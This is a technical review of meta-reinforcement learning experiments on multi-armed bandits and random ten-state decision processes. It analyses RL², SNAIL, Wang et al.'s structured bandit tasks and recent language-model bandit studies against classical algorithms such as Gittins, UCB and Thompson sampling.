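The shortfall at 50 arms and 500 pulls may occur because the network cannot store the information it needs, or because outer training fails to find good weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues kept the network architecture but replaced reinforcement learning with supervised learning, training the network on records of the Gittins strategy's play. When the trained network played test bandits by itself, it collected as much reward as the Gittins strategy.

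So with the right weights, this network can play 500 pulls on 50 arms much better than RL² did. This is plausible because a record of successes and failures for 50 arms takes 100 numbers, and the network's hidden state has 256. Duan and colleagues concluded that the outer reinforcement learning algorithm was the immediate bottleneck, although they expected that extremely long trials might also need a better architecture.

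The result concerns what the network can represent and leaves open how reinforcement learning could find such a solution. Supervised learning was much easier because the network received the right choice after every history, 500 times per trial, and never had to discover that trying unfamiliar arms can increase reward. A different architecture might still help outer training find good weights, even if memory was not the limit. Duan and colleagues also give no figures for the test, and equal reward does not prove that the network made the same choices as the Gittins strategy. Imitation is of little use as a practical remedy because it requires a good strategy to copy, and the method is meant to work without one.

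### Why long trials are hard

Outer training has to work out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. An exploratory pull at the start of a trial may slightly improve hundreds of later pulls. Training has to separate this effect from the randomness in all the other payouts, and longer trials contain more of that randomness.

The settings that Duan and colleagues used for their bandits suggest how this went wrong. To judge whether an action did better than expected, they trained a second recurrent network to estimate $V(h_t)$, the discounted reward still to come after history $h_t$. With $\gamma$ as the discount factor, the surprise at step $t$ is

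$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),$$

and the credit for the action adds up this surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Duan et al. set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $\lambda$ to 0.3. The weight is then 0.30 after one pull, 0.09 after two and less than 0.01 after four. A low $\lambda$ reduces the effect of luck in later payouts on the estimate. However, an exploratory pull can only get credit for a benefit that arrives 100 pulls later through $V$. The second network must already have learned to assign a higher value to histories with more information about the arms, and it has to learn this from a policy that may not yet use that information.

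Two other settings make long trials harder. The discount factor gives almost no weight to payouts several hundred pulls ahead, although finding a good arm early in a 500-pull trial still raises those payouts. Each update also used 250,000 pulls, which come from 25,000 different bandits when trials last 10 pulls but from only 500 when they last 500. Duan and colleagues report a single set of values for all their bandits, so their results do not show how much each factor contributed.

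### SNAIL and trials of 1,000 pulls

In *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) kept the outer algorithm and its settings but changed the network. They suspected that recurrent networks were limited by having to carry all past information through the hidden state, one step at a time. Their model, SNAIL, uses two kinds of layers to access earlier steps directly.

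In a temporal convolution, each step combines its own information with that of a step a fixed distance earlier. The distance doubles from layer to layer, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the trial's length. A stack for 500 pulls has 9 layers, and one for 1,000 pulls has 10. An attention layer instead selects earlier steps by their content. From each step $s$ it computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$, and from the current step $t$ a query $q_t$. It then reads out

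$$\sum_{s\le t} w_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad w_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. Steps whose keys match the query get most of the weight, however long ago they occurred. For bandits, SNAIL's policy used two stacks of convolutions followed by one attention layer.

Mishra and colleagues repeated the nine settings and added a tenth, with 50 arms and 1,000 pulls. Their model, SNAIL, earned average rewards close to those of RL² in most of the nine. The table below shows the average rewards with 50 arms and at least 100 pulls. The last column shows what a player who knew the best arm would earn.

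| Pulls | Recurrent network | SNAIL | Gittins | Best arm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 98.0 |
| 500 | 438.9 | 442.6 | 463.7 | 490.2 |
| 1,000 | 847.4 | 889.8 | 944.1 | 980.4 |

The recurrent network's figures for 100 and 500 pulls repeat the RL² results. Its rescaled score falls from 0.88 at 500 pulls to 0.78 at 1,000, where SNAIL scores 0.88. SNAIL is slightly ahead at 500 pulls, where its 95 per cent interval is ±2.5, and clearly ahead at 1,000.

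RL²'s score of 847.4 over 1,000 pulls is lower than its 500-pull network would be expected to reach with its memory cleared halfway through. Starting again on the same bandit, that network would score 2 × 438.9, or 877.8, on average, which is 30 more than the network trained for the full 1,000 pulls. Too little memory can therefore hardly explain the lower score, which again points to outer training. SNAIL does little better than its own 500-pull network would with the same reset: 889.8 against 2 × 442.6, or 885.2, a difference within its interval of ±5.6. The RL² comparison assumes that the recurrent network at 1,000 pulls was similar to the earlier ones. Mishra and colleagues label it an LSTM, whereas Duan and colleagues had used a GRU, and no interval is given for the LSTM's score.

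SNAIL's gain shows that architecture matters even when the outer algorithm is fixed, a possibility the imitation test had left open. The gain does not seem to come from attention, because the model did just as well on bandits when Mishra and colleagues removed the attention layer. They attribute this to the problem's simplicity, since a good strategy only has to update running totals. When they instead removed the convolutions and kept attention, adding a code for each step's position, the model did no better than random play, even with more attention layers.

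That attention-only model was in effect a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Mishra and colleagues suspected that pure attention has trouble relating neighbouring steps, but later work suggests that the training procedure was the problem. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) reports that in 2022 Melo trained transformers in much the same way as RL², with starting weights chosen to keep training stable, and that they matched or exceeded earlier meta-reinforcement learning methods.

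### Transformers on bandits in 2025 and 2026

Language models let researchers study outer training without the memory problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 on five-armed bandits. Before every pull, the prompt listed how often the model had pulled each arm and that arm's average reward, so the model had nothing to remember. Training trials lasted 50 pulls and test trials up to 300.

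They compared several training signals. One was the bandit's own reward, as in RL². Two others trained the model to imitate UCB, either by giving it a reward of 1 whenever it chose the arm UCB would have chosen or by supervised learning on worked UCB calculations. On bandits with normally distributed payouts, the larger model before training averaged 0.55 per pull over the first 50 pulls. Training on the bandit's reward raised this to 0.81. Both forms of imitation reached 0.92, close to UCB's own 0.91. Over 300 pulls, the averages were 1.01 for training on the bandit's reward and 1.05 for both forms of imitation.

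Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment, since a reward for matching UCB depends only on the current choice. On five arms, the smaller model did not improve when its training signal came from the payout rates of the arms it chose, but it did learn with UCB as a teacher. The 2016 imitation test showed the same pattern, but here limited memory cannot explain it. The evaluation used only 64 test bandits, so small differences between methods mean little.

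Their results also repeat the split between earning reward and finding the best arm. The larger model, when rewarded for matching UCB, earned more than Thompson sampling over 300 pulls (1.05 against 1.00 per pull). Yet in 9.4 per cent of test bandits it never pulled the best arm again after pull 150, which did not happen to Thompson sampling once. In its written reasoning the model usually stated a variant of the UCB formula,

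$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\log(n_i+1)}{n_i}},$$

with $\hat\mu_i$ and $n_i$ as in UCB1. In this variant the bonus of a neglected arm no longer grows while the arm waits, so an arm that starts badly may never get another chance.

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning generally makes language models greedier. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that their models explored too little before training and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning increased exploration. By contrast, training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the bandit's reward raised the share of pulls that went to the arm with the best average so far from 65 to 92 per cent.

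*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) extends the imitation test to transformers by training one to copy a UCB strategy on four-armed bandits. Unlike the 2016 test, it compares individual choices as well as total reward. On trials of the training length, at most 16 pulls, the transformer's action probabilities differed from those of UCB by 0.009 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At 32 pulls the difference was about 0.019. An untrained transformer differed by 0.49. The copying therefore remained accurate at twice the training length, but these trials are much shorter than the 500-pull trials on which RL² had trouble.

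*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) did reach 500 pulls. One of its transformers learned to predict the next action and reward in recorded play by an expert such as Thompson sampling. On bandits with normally distributed payouts, its regret closely matched Thompson sampling's. A transformer can therefore handle trials of this length when it learns by supervised prediction, much like the recurrent network that copied Gittins.

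They then tested whether this transformer, and two others trained to predict the best arm, work like Thompson sampling. For a bandit with fixed payout rates, the order of past results carries no information, so sorting the history by reward should leave the action probabilities unchanged. Sorting changed them in all three models, by more than chance could explain. Chen and colleagues were able to give two of the models an architecture that ignores order, which removed this effect. Those two still failed a related test that changed individual payouts but kept each arm's number of pulls and average payout the same. Each test used 5,000 bandits, enough to detect very small deviations, so the failures do not mean that the models played badly. They confirm that a network can match a well-known algorithm's reward without doing the same calculation.

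## Wang et al.: four bandit tasks with increasing structure

Wang and colleagues started with bandits like those of Duan and colleagues, in which pulling an arm gives information about that arm only. They then moved to tasks with regularities that a network can learn across trials and use within each one. In their second experiment, the payout rates of the two arms always add up to 1. In the third, the payout of a poor arm reveals which arm is best. In the fourth, the payout rates change during the trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others.

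### Two independent arms

In the first task, each bandit had two arms, with payout rates drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and held fixed for 100 pulls. Wang and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 bandits, or 2 million pulls, and tested it with fixed weights on 300 new ones. Their curves show the average regret of the best five of 100 networks trained with different settings.

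The networks had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than Gittins. Kaufmann found the finite-horizon index nearly optimal for two uniform arms, so the networks' extra regret over Gittins is roughly how far they fell short of optimal play.

The wins over the other two algorithms are weaker evidence, because Thompson sampling still explores on the last pulls and UCB probably explored far too much. Wang and colleagues mention adjusting UCB's constant only in their fourth experiment, and the standard value is well above the values that worked best for Duan and colleagues. A year later, in the slides for a talk, *Multiple scales of task and reward-based learning*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2017) described the result more modestly as comparable to standard bandit algorithms.

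In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) plotted individual trials from the bandit experiments. The network tried both arms before settling on the better one. It took longer to settle when the arms had reward rates of 0.6 and 0.4 than when they had rates of 0.25 and 0.75, which are easier to tell apart.

### Two arms whose rates add up to 1

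In the second experiment, arm 1 pays 1 with probability $p$ and arm 2 pays 1 with probability $1-p$. A payout of 1 from arm 1 is as likely as a payout of 0 from arm 2, and both are the same evidence about $p$. Pulling either arm is therefore equally informative, so the player never has a reason to pull the one that looks worse. Kobzar and Kohn (2022) point out in *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* that this removes the usual conflict between exploration and exploitation.

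The best strategy only has to keep one running count. With $s_i$ ones and $f_i$ zeros from arm $i$, let

$$D=(s_1+f_2)-(s_2+f_1).$$

The player should pull arm 1 if $D$ is positive and arm 2 if it is negative, and may choose either if it is zero. Kobzar and Kohn show that this rule is optimal whatever the gap between the two rates, so knowing the gap would not help the player.

Standard UCB, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index update only the estimate for the arm just pulled. Suppose arm 1 has given a reward of 1 twice and 0 once. If $p$ is uniform, the expected rates are 3/5 for arm 1 and 2/5 for arm 2, so the player should stay with arm 1. An algorithm that keeps separate counts also estimates 3/5 for arm 1, but its estimate for the untried arm 2 stays at 1/2 and is very uncertain. Thompson sampling would then switch to arm 2 with probability 0.4.

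Wang and colleagues used four versions of this bandit, and the regret of the counting rule gives a standard for judging them. Each pull moves the count towards the better arm with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$ and away from it with probability $(1-\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the rates. Adding up the chances that the rule picks the worse arm gives an average of $1/(2\Delta^2)$ wrong pulls in a long trial. Each wrong pull adds $\Delta$ to the expected regret, for a total of $1/(2\Delta)$. Over 100 pulls, the values are as follows.

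| Version | Payout rates | Regret of the counting rule | Regret of random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Medium | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Hard | 0.4 and 0.6 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Uniform | $p$ and $1-p$, with $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1 | 1.2 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues left the counting rule out of their comparison, although it was old. In the easy, medium and hard versions, a player who knows the two rates still has to find out which arm has which rate. According to *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2022), Bradt and colleagues proved decades ago that always pulling the arm that currently looks better is optimal when the two rates add up to 1. Feldman extended this to other pairs of payout distributions. Chen, Lin and Zhang proved that for arms paying 0 or 1, the same strategy also maximises the probability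 of reaching any given number of wins.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can sometimes tailor an algorithm to a particular structure, though usually only after extensive analysis. They cite a more general rival, UCB-S, from Lattimore and Munos (2014). *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* introduces it as a variant of UCB for arms whose average payouts all depend on one unknown parameter. At each step, UCB-S keeps the parameter values compatible with the results from every arm, then pulls the arm that could have the highest average payout under one of those values. For the linked bandits, if the rates differ, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the trial lasts, whereas ordinary UCB's keeps growing.

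UCB-S must be given the formula that links the arms, whereas the network had to learn the link from sampled bandits, which is an advantage when nobody knows the formula. However, the networks trained on linked arms only performed about as well as Gittins on those arms. A Gittins index computed for independent arms is not optimal for linked ones, so this result doesn't show how close the networks came to the regret of the counting rule.

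### Training on one version and testing on another

Wang and colleagues trained networks on each of the four linked versions and on independent arms, then tested every network on all five distributions. For each of the 25 combinations of training and test distribution, they again averaged the results of the five best networks.

On every version with linked arms, networks trained on linked arms had lower regret than those trained on independent arms. Wang and colleagues (2018) found the same effect on bandits with reward rates of 0.25 and 0.75, where the network trained on linked arms identified the better arm sooner. Networks without the reward as an input performed at chance level even on the easy version.

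On independent arms, by contrast, training on any linked version made performance worse. The counting rule shows why this should happen. In half of all bandits with independent uniform rates, both rates lie on the same side of 1/2, which is impossible with linked arms. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.7, wins on the worse arm keep adding evidence in its favour, and a player following the rule settles permanently on that arm in 30 per cent of long trials. If the rates are 0.3 and 0.1, each loss counts as evidence for the other arm, so the player keeps switching and pulls the worse arm a third of the time, however long the trial lasts. The networks may not have learned exactly this rule, but any strategy that treats a loss on one arm as evidence for the other will have similar trouble.

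Networks trained on the easy or medium version did well on the uniform version. On the hard version, they did as well as networks trained on it, or slightly better. The easy and medium distributions each contain only two bandits, one with the better arm on the left and one with it on the right, while the uniform distribution has a continuous range of payout rates. The same counting rule is optimal in all of them, so a network that has learned it on the easy version does not need to adapt to the others.

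Networks trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other linked versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge may constrain the learned algorithm more after hard training, perhaps because the original problem is difficult to solve. The difficulty of training seems the better explanation. A network that played the hard version optimally would also play the others optimally, and no other network could beat it on the hard version except by luck. Networks trained on easier versions did at least as well on the hard version, so hard training probably failed to produce the best strategy.

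The hard version gives a much weaker training signal. Its arms differ by 0.2 in average reward instead of 0.8, and single payouts vary more, so measuring the difference to the same relative precision takes about 43 times as many pulls as in the easy version. Regret also makes the poor transfer look worse, because a wrong pull adds 0.8 to regret in the easy version and only 0.2 in the hard one. A network that makes the same number of mistakes in both therefore has four times the regret in the easy version.

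### An arm that reveals the best arm

With linked rates, the player can always pull the arm that looks better, but the third task requires giving up some immediate reward to find the best arm. It has eleven arms with fixed rewards and only five pulls per trial. Among arms 1 to 10, one target arm gives 5 and the other nine give 1. Arm 11 gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. The target is chosen at random for each trial, but arm 11 always identifies it.

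At the start of a trial, each of the first ten arms has an expected payout of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.4. Arm 11 has an expected payout of only 0.55, but after pulling it the player can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls. The expected total is

$$0.55+4\times5=20.55.$$

The alternative is to try the first ten arms one by one and stay with the target after finding it. Such a player pulls the target on pull $k$ with probability $k/10$, either for the first time or again. The expected reward on that pull is $1+0.4k$, and the total is

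$$1.4+1.8+2.2+2.6+3.0=11.$$

The trained network learned to pull arm 11 once and the target four times. Compared with blind search, this strategy lowers expected reward by 0.85 on the first pull but raises it by 9.55 over the whole trial.

Thompson sampling can never choose arm 11, even though Wang and colleagues gave it the true prior. Whichever target it samples, one of the first ten arms pays 5, while arm 11 pays at most 1. It therefore searches the first ten arms at random and earns 11 on average. UCB does worse because it pulls every arm once before repeating any. With eleven arms and five pulls, it never pulls the target twice, so it earns at most 7 on average.

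### Rivals that value information

Wang and colleagues cite *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), which describes almost the same task. There, one of $K$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, while an additional action gives a small reward but reveals which of the $K$ is best. Thompson sampling and UCB never take the revealing action, because it cannot be the best one. They rule out the other actions one at a time, so their expected regret grows in proportion to $K$.

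The same paper discusses two methods that do value such information. The knowledge gradient scores action $a$ by

$$\mu_a+m\left(\mathbb{E}[V'\mid a]-V\right),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the expected immediate reward, $m$ is the number of pulls left afterwards, and $V$ and $V'$ are the highest expected payouts of any arm before and after the result is known. In the eleven-arm task, $V$ starts at 1.4. Pulling arm 11 raises it to 5, so this arm scores 0.55 + 4 × 3.6 = 14.95. Pulling any other arm raises it to 1.8 on average, for a score of 1.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.

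Information-directed sampling, Russo and Van Roy's own method, chooses actions so as to minimise the ratio

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret of the next pull})^2}{\text{expected information about which action is best}}.$$

Information here means the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Pulling arm 11 has an expected regret of 4.45 and reveals which of the ten equally likely arms is the target, which yields $\ln 10$, or 2.30, of information. Its ratio of squared regret to information is 8.6. Each of the other arms has an expected regret of 3.6 but yields only 0.33 of information, for a ratio of about 40.

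So both methods would pull arm 11 first and then the target, earning the same 20.55 as the network. Beating Thompson sampling shows that outer training can produce a strategy that gives up immediate reward for information, which Thompson sampling cannot do by design. It is little evidence of how the network would compare with a planner that takes the value of information into account, and on this task the network could at best have matched such a planner.

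The task is also simpler than it may appear, because there are only ten possible versions, one for each target arm, and the network met all of them in training. Wang and colleagues gave each possible reward its own input signal to make learning easier, so the network did not have to interpret 0.2 as a number. It had to learn which target arm went with each of ten signals, and that a payout of 1 identifies arm 10 as the target only when it comes from arm 11, since ordinary arms also pay 1.

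The strategy was still not easy to discover. Pulling arm 11 loses reward until the network can interpret its payouts, so early training should discourage that choice. The training term that favours random actions probably helped, because it faded only gradually and gave the network time to learn what the payouts meant.

### Payout rates that change

In the first three tasks, a result from the start of the trial is as informative as a recent one. The fourth task again has two arms with rates $p$ and $1-p$, but $p$ jumps to new values at random moments, so recent results are more informative. Jumps are rare in low-volatility trials and frequent in high-volatility ones, and the network can infer which kind of trial it is in only from its own results. These trials last 100 steps according to the main text but 150 according to the paper's table of settings.

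A standard model of learning from such results is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which comes from psychology. After a payout $r$, it changes the estimate $V$ of the chosen arm by a fraction of the error:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha(r-V).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how quickly old payouts lose influence. With $\alpha=0.5$, the latest payout has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the one before that 0.125. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081.

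The best learning rate depends on the volatility. Suppose an arm's rate drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the player keeps pulling it. With $\alpha=0.1$, the average estimate takes seven pulls to fall below 0.5, while with $\alpha=0.5$ it takes two. But a high learning rate makes the estimate less steady. While the arm's rate stays at 0.9, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.07 with $\alpha=0.1$. A good learner should therefore use a higher learning rate when jumps are frequent.

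The network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best single learning rate, 0.5. The comparisons with UCB and Thompson sampling are not very informative. UCB, as Wang and colleagues describe it, does not discount old results. They adapted Thompson sampling to changing reward rates, but their version assumed a gradual random walk with the same volatility in every trial, whereas the actual rates jumped. The link between the arms may also have helped the network, independently of any adjustment to volatility. The Rescorla-Wagner learner is a more useful comparison because it discounts old results at a well-chosen rate and lacks only the ability to change that rate.

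### Estimating the network's learning rate

To test for such an adjustment, Wang and colleagues fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to the network's choices. They joined the trials into blocks of ten with the same volatility and estimated the parameters separately for each block. In a common form of the model, the probability of choosing arm 1 is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+e^{-\beta(V_1-V_2)}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

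The parameter $\beta$ determines how strongly choices depend on the difference between the two estimates. The lapse rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices that the model treats as random and independent of the estimates.

They compared four models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises additional parameters. All four models estimated $\beta$ for each block, but they differed in whether they also estimated $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$, both or neither. When not estimated, $\alpha$ was fixed at 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.

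Models with a separate learning rate for each block described the network's choices better than models with a fixed one, and the estimated rates were higher in volatile blocks. Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on the choices of the Rescorla-Wagner learner with $\alpha=0.5$. A variable learning rate did not improve the fit, and the estimates were near the true value in both kinds of block. This control makes it unlikely that the fitting method created the difference.

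Adding a lapse rate also improved the fit for the network. Some of its choices therefore did not follow from the estimated values as the model assumes, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network's algorithm is not exactly Rescorla-Wagner. The fitted learning rate summarises behaviour, and the network need not contain a quantity corresponding to $\alpha$. A Bayesian learner that computes the probability of a recent jump would also respond more strongly to new results in volatile trials, so the same fit would assign it a higher learning rate.

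### A volatility change within the trial

In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues test the adjustment more directly, with a simulation based on a 2007 experiment by Behrens and colleagues in which human participants learned faster when payout rates were changing. Each trial had 200 steps. The better arm's payout rate stayed at 0.75 for half of the trial, and in the other half the two arms swapped rates of 0.8 and 0.2 every 25 steps. Some trials began with the stable half and others with the volatile one, so the network had to change its behaviour partway through while its weights stayed fixed.

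The test trials also differed from those in training. In the volatile phases of training, the arms had payout rates of 0 and 1, which swapped with probability 0.2 at each step, or every five steps on average. In the volatile half of a test trial, the rates swapped much less often, and payouts were less predictable from the current rates.

Wang and colleagues trained eight networks from different random starting points, for 40,000 trials each, and estimated their learning rates from sliding windows of ten steps. Like the human participants, the networks had higher learning rates in the volatile half, whether it came first or second. Wang and colleagues also built a Bayesian model with the process that generated the training trials built in, and estimated its learning rate from its choices in the same way. This model does not use the Rescorla-Wagner rule either, but its estimated learning rate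 also varied with volatility.

Wang et al. trained with a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward two steps ahead counts for 1 per cent of its value. Discounting this steep would make it nearly impossible to learn a task where the benefits of exploration are spread over many pulls. It does no harm here, because the arms are linked and every pull is equally informative. The volatility experiments therefore test how a network weighs old and new results, and involve no trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

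The estimated learning rates within a trial were far higher than the outer algorithm's learning rate of 0.00005. Wang and colleagues take this to illustrate that the learned algorithm can differ from the one that trained it. The two rates are not directly comparable, however, because the inner one scales changes to an estimated payout and the outer one scales changes to network weights. The inner rate also rises and falls with volatility while the outer rate stays constant, which is better evidence that the algorithms differ.

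Finally, Wang and colleagues looked for volatility in the hidden state. In each test trial, they checked whether each unit's activity differed between stable and volatile periods, controlling for the previous reward, the next action and the current payout rate. About 37 per cent of the units showed a significant difference after correction for the number of units. This supports the view that the network tracks volatility rather than merely reacting more strongly to surprising payouts. But the result is a correlation, and they did not test whether altering those units would change the learning rate.

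## Duan et al.: random decision processes with ten states

In a bandit problem, the agent faces the same choice at every pull. In the second experiment by Duan and colleagues, each action also moves the agent to another state, where the same five actions have different rewards. The agent has to learn the reward for each action in each state and where the action leads. An action with a modest reward can be worth taking if it tends to lead to a better state.

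Each task has 10 states and 5 actions. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the training program draws an average reward and a list of ten transition probabilities:

$$\mu(s,a)\sim\mathcal N(1,1),\qquad P(\cdot\mid s,a)\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1).$$

Each reward follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s,a)$ and variance 1. The flat Dirichlet distribution makes every list of ten probabilities that add up to 1 equally likely. Every episode begins in the first state and lasts 10 steps. Duan and colleagues tested trials of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 episodes, so trials ranged from 100 to 1,000 steps.

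This construction makes Bayesian updating easy. After an action in a given state has produced $k$ rewards with sum $R$, its expected reward is $(1+R)/(1+k)$, so a first reward of 2.4 raises the estimate from 1 to 1.7. If $k_{s'}$ of those $k$ tries led to state $s'$, the estimated probability of going there is $(k_{s'}+1)/(k+10)$, so a first try that leads to $s'$ raises the estimate only from 0.10 to 0.18.

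### Rivals that plan with an estimated model

The hand-designed algorithms all estimate a model of the task and then plan with it. For a given model, dynamic programming finds the best policy. With $h$ steps left in the episode, the value of an action is

$$Q_h(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_{h-1}(s',a'),\qquad Q_0=0.$$

The algorithms differ in the model they use.

- **PSRL**, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, extends Thompson sampling. At the start of each episode it draws one complete model from the posterior, and it follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends.
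- **OPSRL** is the corresponding optimistic variant, which leans towards actions with uncertain payouts.
- **UCRL2** extends the idea behind UCB1. It considers all models that are compatible with the results so far and plans with the most favourable one. Its optimism covers transitions as well as rewards, so it may assume that a rarely tried action leads to a good state.
- **BEB** plans with an estimated model but adds a bonus to the reward of states and actions that the agent has seldom tried.
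- **Greedy** play follows the best policy for the single most probable model, which it updates once per episode. **Epsilon-greedy** play does the same but sometimes picks a random action.

Duan and colleagues took their implementations of the classic algorithms from TabulaRL, a software package by Ian Osband. The task distribution matches a prior that Bayesian methods commonly use, so it did not disadvantage those methods.

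### A lead that disappears in longer trials

The average total reward per trial was as follows.

| Episodes | Random | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy | PSRL | UCRL2 | BEB | OPSRL | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 134.8 | 132.8 | 138.1 | 146.6 | 150.2 | 144.1 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 368.8 | 377.3 | 408.8 | 424.1 | 427.8 | 425.2 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 769.3 | 823.3 | 904.4 | 918.9 | 917.8 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
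| 75 | 749.9 | 1172.9 | 1293.9 | 1417.1 | 1427.6 | 1422.6 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1578.5 | 1778.2 | 1939.5 | 1942.1 | 1935.1 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

Duan and colleagues write that, surprisingly, their method outperforms the others "by a large margin" when there are fewer episodes. At 10 episodes, RL² earns 4 per cent more than BEB, the best of the other methods. But random play already earns a reward of 1 per step, so comparing each method's gain over random play is more informative.

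| Episodes | Best rival | Rival's gain | RL²'s gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | BEB | 50.1 | 56.1 | +12% |
| 25 | BEB | 177.6 | 195.5 | +10% |
| 50 | OPSRL | 431.0 | 436.4 | +1% |
| 75 | OPSRL | 699.3 | 678.9 | −3% |
| 100 | OPSRL | 974.5 | 914.3 | −6% |

A lead of 10 to 12 per cent is substantial. On the same measure, the largest lead over Gittins in the bandit experiment with 100 pulls was only 2 per cent. It is fair to call the lead over PSRL "large", since PSRL's gain at 10 episodes is only about two thirds of RL²'s, but "clear" would be a more accurate word for the lead over BEB.

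In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2025) tested other networks on 1,000 tasks of this kind and reported standard errors of about 0.8 for trials of 100 steps (10 episodes), 3.7 for 500 steps (50 episodes) and 7.4 for 1,000 steps (100 episodes). By that standard, RL²'s lead of 6.0 at 10 episodes and its deficit of 60.2 at 100 are both well beyond chance, but its lead of 5.4 at 50 episodes could easily be chance. At 100 episodes, RL² also trails PSRL, UCRL2 and BEB, and beats only the two greedy rules. Duan and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that outer training gets harder as trials get longer, as it did with bandits.

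### How many unknowns matter

Duan and colleagues count 140 unknown quantities in the task and argue that the agent has too little data to estimate them all well by the tenth episode. They suggest that RL² leads in short trials because it copes with this by exploiting sooner than the other algorithms.

The count of 140 does not match the construction. Ten states with five actions each give 50 average rewards. Each of the 50 state-action pairs also has ten transition probabilities, nine of them free because they add up to 1, which makes another 450, for a total of 500. The count would be 140 if the next state did not depend on the action, since that leaves 10 × 9 free transition probabilities and 50 rewards.

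With 500 unknowns, data are even scarcer. After 10 episodes, the agent has tried each combination of state and action twice on average. Even in the long trials, the average after 100 episodes is only 20 tries, and an estimate of a transition probability around 0.10 still has a standard error of about 0.05. The hand-designed algorithms are ahead by then, so the agent evidently doesn't need a good estimate of the full dynamics to do well.

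The transitions hardly matter in these tasks. Suppose a player knows every average reward and always takes the action with the highest one, regardless of where it leads. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 is 2.16 on average, so this player earns an average of 21.6 per episode. Planning ahead can add little, because each action spreads its probability over all ten states. The expected value of the next state varies between actions with a standard deviation of only about 0.2, compared with 1 for the immediate reward. By a rough calculation, perfect planning would increase earnings by about 1 per cent.

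The experiment is thus close to ten five-armed bandits, with the environment largely deciding which one the agent plays next. Unlike a single bandit, it requires the network to keep separate records for ten states and use the right one at each step. It is a weak test of whether the network can learn transitions and plan with them, since a network that did not use the transitions could score almost as well. For the same reason, the shortage of data in short trials matters mainly for estimating the 50 rewards.

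### Does the network exploit sooner?

RL²'s lead cannot come only from exploiting sooner. If the other algorithms lost mainly by exploring too much, greedy play should do well in the shortest trials, as it did on bandits with 10 pulls. But on these decision processes, with 10 episodes, greedy play gains only 34.7 over random play, compared with 50.1 for BEB and 56.1 for RL². Exploration clearly helps even in trials this short, so RL² must also explore efficiently.

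Another possible reason is that RL² learns within an episode. PSRL, OPSRL and the two greedy rules keep the same policy for all 10 steps, whereas the network's hidden state changes after every step. With ten states and ten steps, the agent returns to a state it has already visited about three or four times per episode. If an action gave a low reward on the first visit, RL² can try another on the next visit, but the other methods cannot change their policy until the next episode.

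We can estimate the advantage for the first episode. A player with no information earns an average of 1 per step. On a second visit to a state, the player can repeat the first action if it paid more than 1 and otherwise switch, which raises the expected reward to 1.28. Over three or four of these visits, this adds about 1 point in the first episode, compared with a lead over BEB of 6.0 for the whole trial. The delay matters less over 100 episodes, so this explanation also fits the shrinking lead. Whether it applies to BEB and UCRL2 depends on how often Duan and colleagues let them replan, which the paper does not specify.

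As with bandits, RL² could also learn to explore less near the end of a trial, which PSRL does not do. Duan and colleagues report only total rewards, but rewards for each episode would help to distinguish these explanations. If the network led in the first few episodes, within-episode learning would be the more likely cause. A lead only in the last episodes would suggest better timing of exploration.

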